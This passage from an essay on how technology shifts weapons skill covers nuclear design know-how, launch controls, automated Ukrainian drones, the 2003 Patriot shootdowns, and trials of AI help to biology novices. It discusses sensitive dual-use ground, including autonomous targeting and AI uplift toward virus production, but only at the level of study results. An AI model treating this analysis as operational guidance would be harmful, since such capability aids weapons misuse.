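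MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers' computer programs had up to a million lines, yet the designers considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the energy actually released. They also relied on judgement, and one of them who tried to put everything into a classified textbook found that he couldn't. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and they estimated that the United States had only fifty to seventy such people in the late 1980s. Manufacturing required judgement too. When a part arrived with a scratch, someone had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

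The countries that followed the United States provide the third body of evidence. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the national programmes, from which one can work out how long each took:

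| Country | Programme began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (first weapon, untested) | 8 |

No later country built a bomb faster than the Americans, although all of them knew that it was possible. But these countries differed in funding and urgency, and each had to produce its own fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken, so the table is weak evidence about tacit knowledge in particular.

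Livermore's early history avoids that problem. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to American fissile material and Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two tests failed, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. But Livermore was deliberately trying something new, so these failures don't show that it would have failed to reproduce an old design. As of the mid-1990s, every foreign programme that had tested a bomb seemed to have succeeded the first time, including those with far less help than Livermore. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

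Iraq is also a mixed case. It bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies but still had no bomb after some fifteen years, when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, but so did Israel's bombing of a reactor in 1981.

The designers also had a motive to stress judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and judgement supposedly depended on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have gained by saying that the programs were enough. A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons allow more error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts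 could make a crude device fairly quickly.

Some know-how also passes into machines. At Los Alamos a group of women did the arithmetic on hand-operated calculators, with one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. Anyone can now buy a computer that does all of it. And people are unlikely to forget that the bomb works. That knowledge alone made later programmes easier to start, since until 1945 the German and Soviet governments had both doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale.

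In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in a CIA journal, Dennis makes the more modest claim that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", which delays a programme and makes it more expensive but does not stop a determined state. According to news reports he cites, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. The evidence supports the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme much better than the claim that people could forget how to build nuclear weapons.

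### Do weapons that are hard to make favour strong states?

Ten weeks after Hiroshima, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that the bomb's political effect would depend on how difficult it was to make. Weapons that are expensive or difficult to make tend to produce despotism, he wrote, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic. Because only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of making an atomic bomb, he expected two or three super-states, unable to conquer each other, to divide the world between them and remain in a permanent "cold war".

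Orwell's rule is based only on how hard a weapon is to make. The longbow was cheap, but it was democratic only where many people had spent years practising with it, as the rulers Allen and Leeson describe knew. Training hardly matters with the bomb, because a population of highly skilled bomber pilots would not threaten a government that kept the bombs.

Orwell's essay was only moderately accurate about who would get the bomb. The Soviet Union had one within a few years, as he expected. Britain and France eventually got one too, followed by China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, four countries that were not rich at the time. MacKenzie notes that China's test in 1964 showed other developing countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build a bomb. Orwell wrote that simple weapons give "claws to the weak", but North Korea has obtained some protection against much stronger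 states from a very complex one. But Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear powers never appeared, partly because a bomb is difficult to build and partly because countries such as Germany and Japan could have built one and chose not to.

Orwell was right that the bomb would favour the state over the individual. All nine owners of nuclear weapons are states, and no rebel army, company or private person is known to have one. The rebels of 1549 could capture or borrow cannon, but nobody since 1945 has started a revolt with a nuclear weapon. His prediction of despotism looks less accurate, because the owners include France and India as well as North Korea. Yet even in the democracies, very few people can decide to use the bomb.

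### What the person who gives the order has to know

Delivering a nuclear weapon takes a lot of skill. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces trained a special group to do it, and crews had to wait for weather clear enough to see the target. Today it also takes submarine and missile crews, and people who make sure orders reach them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's power to order a strike.

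The president can order a nuclear strike without understanding the work that makes it possible. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president picks from a book of prepared war plans, or asks for another if there is time, and proves his identity with codes from a card he is supposed to carry at all times. Planners have already chosen the targets and matched weapons to them, and lawyers have checked the options. The book is a kind of delegated tool, because it lets the president use the planners' skill. The card confirms his identity but doesn't test how well he understands the choice. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a history of American launch authority from the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025).

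Harry Truman had even less to do in 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's part as "noninterference". Groves drafted the order to attack Japan, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. The order gave the commander in the Pacific some choice over when to strike and which of four cities to hit. Truman was having lunch on a ship when he heard about Hiroshima.

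That changed on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week, and the chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. The rule that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, known as *sole authority*, therefore began as a way to prevent their use.

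### How states put the difficulty back

A rule about who may order the use of a nuclear weapon does not stop anyone else from using it. Early bombs had no locks, so whoever had one could set it off. In 1948 Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. He relied on separating authority from custody. Under a 1946 law, a civilian commission held the bombs, and the armed forces had to get them from the commission before using them.

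This was workable when the country had only 9 bombs, as in 1946, or 13, as in 1947, and the air force expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it planned to be ready in two hours, so a bomb in a civilian store was of little use. The government moved weapons to the forces and to allied bases. President Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use them if a major attack came and they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

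The Kennedy administration's answer was the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a presidential memorandum from June 1962 on such locks for weapons in NATO, and another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, had first called them "prescribed" action links, and "permissive" was meant to sound less restrictive to the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier.

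A coded lock once again makes the weapon harder to use, but a crew without the code cannot overcome this difficulty through skill, however many years they have trained. The people who control the code can also change it, which they could not do with an archer's strength or a gunner's experience.

The *two-person rule* adds difficulty in another way. It forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step alone, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule uses the arithmetic of the toy model for the opposite purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer carries out a genuine order correctly 99% of the time and has a one in a thousand chance of trying to launch without an order. If two independent officers must both act, a genuine order still succeeds 98% of the time, while the chance of an unauthorised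 launch falls to one in a million.

Engineers and commanders constantly have to balance these two numbers. The Sandia Lab News article *Always/Never documentary tells story of nuclear weapon safety, security* reports that after the Second World War, American policymakers demanded weapons that would always work when the president ordered it and never explode because of an accident, a fault, a mistake or malice. A lock makes an unwanted explosion less likely, but it also makes the weapon slightly less likely to work when ordered, since someone may lose the code or fail to receive it.

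Different parts of the armed forces made this trade at different times. According to Knight-Boyle, until 1997 American submarine crews who had lost contact with their superiors were technically able to launch their missiles. The president had held sole legal authority to order the use of nuclear weapons for almost fifty years before every submarine had equipment to enforce it.

### A valid order can still be a mistake

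The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict a first strike.

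The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is now speed, which was not one of Truman's reasons. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to understand the warning and choose a response. Defenders of the system point out that the president can also wait, since American submarines would probably survive an attack.

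Locks and second officers give no protection against a false warning. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

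If a leader had received and believed either warning, that leader could have issued a properly coded order, and two well-trained officers would have had every reason to obey it. Their chances of error would no longer have been independent, so the one-in-a-million figure would not have applied. Giving the order takes no technical skill, but someone in the system still has to be able to recognize a false alarm.

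From 1957, American orders left even less room for such a check. They included an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers all recommended a major revision in October 1968, and he changed the orders to reduce the risk of an all-out war by mistake.

Accidents require a different kind of protection, because a code lock does little to stop a fire or impact from setting off a weapon. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. This was what the designers intended, although we cannot tell from one crash how large the safety margin was. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists measures to prevent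 a nuclear explosion in an accident, such as explosives that are hard to set off unintentionally and sensors that check the weapon's surroundings.

### Why the same methods work less well for guns

The history of the locks shows that how easy a weapon is to use is partly up to its designers. A lieutenant colonel with a bomb in 1948 could have set it off, but his successor could not have set off a locked bomb without permission, even if he was better trained and the bomb was more powerful. The locks restored control about seventeen years after skill had stopped being the main obstacle, without making the weapon harder to operate for people with permission.

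It helped that governments kept control of their nuclear weapons. The United States has nearly 4,000 in its stockpile, and because the government both pays for and guards them, it can call them in and fit better locks, much as a company can restrict access to an AI model it keeps on its own servers. There are hundreds of millions of guns, most of them in private hands. A government can require locks on new guns, but it cannot easily reach the old ones, and owners can remove locks they dislike.

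Guns are made from steel, which is available everywhere, while nuclear weapons need fissile material, which comes from a small number of large plants. Building the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State during the Second World War took up to 45,000 workers. Later plants were smaller but still hard to hide. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail. Some people hope that computing power could be a bottleneck for AI, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons.

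## Have automated weapons reduced the skill their operators need?

Automated weapons don't need plutonium, and their computers can be very cheap. In 2025 a Ukrainian company was making a module for *FPV* (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. Many of these drones carry explosives and blow up when they hit. The module had a camera and a small computer, cost about $50 to $100, and could steer an attack drone into its target. If recent technology has moved skill from a weapon's users to its builders, we should see it in these drones.

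### A drone's mission, step by step

The operators of an ordinary FPV drone have to launch it, navigate to the right area, search the area, identify what is there, choose a target and fly the final approach. The flying is hard because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, sometimes with a delay of two or three seconds, and without the automatic stabilisation that makes a consumer drone easy to fly.

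*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, changes the pilot's work. The pilot enters a PIN, launches the drone and flies it to the area by hand. If jamming cuts the radio link on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches the video, confirms a target and locks on to it. After that the software flies the drone, although a pilot who still has a link can nudge it towards thinner armour.

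Other Ukrainian modules also mark likely targets on the screen, and some Russian designs reportedly go much further.

| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with a guidance module | Most automated Russian designs, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | People | People | People |
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot, with cruise control through jamming | Software |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
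| Identification | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software marking likely targets | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |

By contrast, Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone, which has attacked Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself in 2025, but an operator still flew most of the final approach. One cannot infer much about the skills an operator needs from the term "autonomous drone" without knowing which steps the software has taken over.

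### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also requires less skill from the operator, so more soldiers can use the weapon. These figures come from interviews, not a trial. People at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with them, but some of those companies sell the software, and people who work together may be repeating one estimate. Bondar calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although the ranges allow anything from 3.5-fold to eightfold.

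A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius. The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily the part of the tank it must hit to destroy it. Bondar also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the reported success rates, since a unit needs about eight attempts on average at 12% and fewer than two at 75%, but it may well be the same estimate in another form. If the higher rate covers only drones that got close enough to lock on, comparing it with the rate for all ordinary missions overstates the software's benefit.

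Bondar lists four causes of failure: pilot error, jamming, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, and the difficulty of hitting a moving target. Bondar does not divide the gain from automation among them, but another figure in the study allows a rough estimate of how much comes from replacing the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time, while even highly skilled pilots usually manage only 30–50%. At the midpoints of these ranges, skill raises the success rate from about 12% to 40%, slightly more than tripling it. Going from 40% to 75% nearly doubles the rate again, and practice does not seem to give pilots that second gain.

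Resistance to jamming probably explains much of the second gain, because a drone that has already locked on no longer needs its pilot's signal. But the software also reacts without the two- or three-second delay, so it steers better than any person could over a slow link. The estimate is also weakened because part of an expert's skill lies in avoiding jammers, and the best pilots may get the best drones or the hardest targets. A fairer test would compare AI-guided drones with human-piloted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Any remaining difference would then come mostly from the piloting.

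Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that the software raises the success rate from 30–50% to around 80%. The 30–50% starting rate matches Bondar's figure for highly skilled pilots. If both sources are roughly right, the software multiplies an average pilot's chance of success by about six and a very good pilot's by about two. In the toy model, the novice also gained more than the expert, but the model assumed a tool only as good as the expert. Here the tool seems better than the expert at the step it takes over.

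There is less evidence on training. A Ukrainian instructor told Bondar that training that used to take many hours of flying now takes hours or even minutes, and Bondar's study gives a range of 30 minutes to a day. These times cover only learning to use the autonomous functions. A VGI-9 pilot still has to fly to the area by hand and find a target worth attacking, and drone schools teach both manual and assisted flying. Someone who had spent half an hour learning to lock on could finish a mission after a better pilot had flown the drone within sight of the target, but could not be expected to fly the whole mission.

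### What changed by the end of 2026

Kateryna Stepanenko concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2 June 2025) that neither army had yet used AI drones at scale. Most of these drones had *machine vision*, which lets a drone store an image of a target and follow it, but an operator still had to identify the target first.

Stepanenko's evidence conflicts with some of what makers told Bondar. One company said its module could detect targets and lock on from a kilometre away, and the VGI-9 could supposedly hit vehicles moving at 80 km/h. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, the drones had trouble following moving targets, and units struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to use the software. Footage from January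 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A company commander said Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones, which beat jamming without AI.

These systems have since become much more common. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, by 2026 Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and over 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology. *Smart weapons* gives no hit rate or training time, so the 2025 interviews remain the main evidence on both.

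Reports from the front suggest that the software now helps with search as well as the final approach. In October 2026 Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda quoted someone who was delighted that AI could spot a target a kilometre away and draw a square around it, when a person might not see it at all. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quoted a pilot in the Kharkiv region who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and thought he would probably have missed without AI guidance. His account supports the idea that the software helps pilots do more under heavy jamming, but it is little evidence of how a beginner would do.

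Bad weather can still limit automated drones, because a camera that cannot see through fog hinders software as well as a pilot. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drone forces counted 688 Russian soldiers hit on 12 November and 437 the next day, when Russia attacked under fog. However, the count covers all drones, with and without AI, and depends on how many flew and how many soldiers were in the open.

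The largest change is that some drones can now reportedly choose their own targets. In 2025 Stepanenko described a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval, though Russia was launching only 30 to 50 a day in test groups. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with self-guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. These designs fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, which governments have debated for years in Geneva. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human operator makes the final decision, but Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian developer, disputes that this has always been so. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* reports his account of a combat test near Bakhmut and Chasiv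 Yar in which drones worked completely autonomously. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Stepanenko's judgement about scale is therefore out of date. She is still right that most Ukrainian drones need operators, but this is mainly because Ukraine says it wants a person to pick the target, and less because the software can't.

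### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, provides the strongest evidence against the idea that automation makes weapons easier to use. Its radar detects objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired because they believed they were under attack. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

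That last case shows how much an operator may need to know about an automated system. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, described it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant them to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. The missile flew to the false target's expected position, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

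The tactical director had to know that readying an automated weapon can also fire it, which a gunner with a manual weapon does not have to know. He either had not learned this or forgot it under pressure. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

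Patriot crews' training had concentrated on rote drills and on qualifying them for duty, and it encouraged them to trust the system without question. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

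According to Fox News, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called Patriot a substantial success and credited it with apparently shooting down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes eleven engagements, 18% of them against the wrong target. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, apparently because it includes the F-16.

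Automation made most of those nine successes possible, because people cannot do the calculations for intercepting a ballistic missile in time. Patriot's designers had taken its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly anything on the radar would be a threat. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, with much more air traffic. When the army first deployed it, the army's guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. Crews began to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

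### Why Hawley wanted better-trained crews

Hawley had warned the army about this in 1992, in a paper he did not publish at the time. One of the investigators of the 2003 shootings later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. He argued that automation changes the operator's work more than it reduces it. Instead of controlling each action, operators supervise a machine, watching for hours in case it makes a mistake. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

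People are bad at monitoring automated systems. When something goes wrong, operators have to work out what the machine has been doing before they can correct it, and they may not have time. To overrule it for good reasons, they need to know how it classifies objects, what tends to cause errors and which setting it is in, none of which the operator of a simpler weapon needs to know. Their manual skills also fade because the machine does the routine work, and simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train people for extreme situations. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

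After 1991 the army had done the opposite of what Hawley recommended, shortening training and using less experienced crews. After 2003 it taught operators to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen the training by much. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference. Operators had little time and little information to decide whether to overrule the computer. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in training. Ding blames a software development process in which soldiers try a system only near the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change the design. The Defense Science Board, according to SpaceNews, concluded instead that Patriot had too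 much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

These explanations partly overlap. A crew that knew about the fault might have doubted the label on the Tornado, but only if it could find other evidence within a minute. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better case for training, because understanding what the order would do would have been enough to prevent the shot. Hawley agrees with much of Ding's criticism of the army's development process. He also came to doubt that any training could make people reliable supervisors of such a fast system, which weakens the case for giving the same system better operators.

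### Different floors for ordinary use and recovery

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made the general argument twenty years before the shootings, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but the operator is left with whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, which is usually when the plant is behaving strangely and takes more skill to control.

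People keep manual skills by using them, and automation takes away the practice. The first operators of an automated plant may have run the old one by hand, so they can still step in, but later operators have never run one that way. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an air defence system classifies 990 of every 1,000 objects correctly. An operator who never questions it also gets 990 right. Another operator catches eight of the ten mistakes without adding any, and gets 998 right. Their scores are close, but the first operator lets through five times as many errors. An examiner who tested both on 50 random cases would have a 60% chance of picking only cases the machine gets right, and would then see no difference between the operators. Supervising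 the machine also gives a crew less practice than classifying all 1,000 objects by hand, because the crew has only ten chances to correct it and doesn't know in advance when they will come.

Ordinary use and recovery from failure therefore require different minimum levels of skill. Automation can reduce the skill needed for ordinary use almost to nothing while leaving the skill needed for recovery unchanged, or raising it, because the operator now has to understand the machine as well as the task. Sometimes no amount of skill makes recovery possible. A pilot who sees a drone swerve towards a pile of debris can correct it over a working link, but can at best watch if jamming has cut the controls.

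Automation helps unskilled operators perform better, but how much this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If an FPV drone misses an empty vehicle, the unit can send another, so a soldier with a day's training may be good enough. But an air-defence battery that shoots down its own side's aircraft cannot undo the mistake, and neither can a drone operator who locks on to an ambulance and hits it. Half an hour spent learning to lock on does not teach an operator to tell an ambulance from a military target.

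### Who has the skill now

Software engineers now supply much of the skill that drone pilots no longer need. The Fourth Law's $50 to $100 module uses one algorithm to track the target and another to control the flight, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outlines as it moves. Fitting a module to a new type of drone also takes work. The makers of ZIR, a similar kit, told Bondar that this can take several weeks to a month.

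The engineers in turn depend on people who label images. The software learns to recognise a tank from many pictures in which people have marked one. Ukraine's defence ministry did not have enough staff for this in 2022, so volunteers and private companies helped, and a team called Avengers wrote rules to keep their labels consistent. The team also kept a separate set of images for testing the models, including tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets. By 2026 the ministry's collection had 5 million labelled frames. Software trained on it detected 70% of the enemy equipment visible in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds for each item, and people still had to find the rest.

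The makers of these systems have to keep revising them because the enemy keeps changing its decoys, camouflage and jamming, whereas a gunmaker could sell a good flintlock design for decades. Russian jamming defeated the X2 drone, which the American company Skydio had designed to meet US army requirements from the early 2010s. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 to help them design a better one. For long-range attacks, skill has also moved to planners. A Lyutyi operator told Bondar that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan, with minute-by-minute instructions, from analysts he has never met.

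Skilled builders can still fail if they do not know how people use the weapon. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software tracked missiles less accurately the longer its computer ran. According to Ding, specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer on for so long.

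## How much of the user's skill do AI agents replace?

The makers of a drone's guidance module decide which one or two steps of a mission it takes over, while users of general-purpose AI choose how much of the work to hand over. Someone who wants a computer program can ask an AI model how to write it, write it together with the model, or describe it and come back when it is finished. The same model can therefore replace a small part of the required skill for one user and most of it for another.

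When AI only advises, the user still carries out every step and has to notice when the advice is wrong. Experts might gain more than novices because they ask better questions and catch more mistakes. When AI does some of the steps, it should help novices catch up, as in the toy model. When AI completes the task alone, the user's skill at the steps no longer affects the result, so novices and experts should do about equally well unless experts are better at choosing the goal or rescuing a failed attempt.

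### Advice on a screen

By early 2025 AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Governments and AI companies worried that such a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. But these tests measure only how well the model answers questions, and a beginner also has to know what to ask and which answers to believe.

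In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on questions and programming tasks from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models of mid-2025. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and about 17% with AI as well. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about 3.4 times as high.

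Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on a virology test, against the experts' 22.2%, but the experts led by 32.5% to 25.3% on a molecular biology test. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI replaced a good deal of expert knowledge here, but we can't conclude that novices had caught up with experts, because experts can use AI too.

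In an earlier trial, published in January 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and by 0.25 points for the students. The biologists may have benefited more, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Most tried to check its answers, but checking is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. Those who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. Novices did improve on the AI's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 27.8%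 with AI and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

AI made no clear difference on one collection, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone in that part of the study the scientific paper on which the task was based. Perhaps AI helped elsewhere largely by finding the right information, which these participants already had. The study was not fully randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

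### The same kind of help at a laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that modelled how a laboratory produces a virus.

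Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how much a beginner could do unaided and how much AI would help.

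The AI group did look better on easier measures. More of its members grew cells successfully, and they did so about six days sooner. The group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight.

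| What novices did | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests on a screen (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | about 17% | about 3.4 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

In the toy model, a tool that takes over the first few steps hardly changes the number of novices who finish. The laboratory results fit that pattern, since AI helped people get further but didn't increase the number who finished. But only nine people finished in the whole trial, so chance could have produced the same result.

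### Why the bench was harder than the screen

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, which a written test doesn't require. People learn to keep a sample free of contamination, or to see whether cells are healthy, largely by watching someone else and then practising. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows people what to do with their hands.

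Yet growing cells, which people had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, turned out to be much easier than the other core tasks. More than half of the group without AI managed it. Something else must have held people back in the rest of the sequence. Part of the problem was incorrect advice, which *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models often gave in their conversations with participants. This showed up in the study by Hong and colleagues, where people with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

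An expert might have spotted these mistakes, but a beginner had little to check them against. If beginners fail because the advice is wrong, a better model could help them as soon as it comes out, but if they fail because their hands and eyes are untrained, they still need practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

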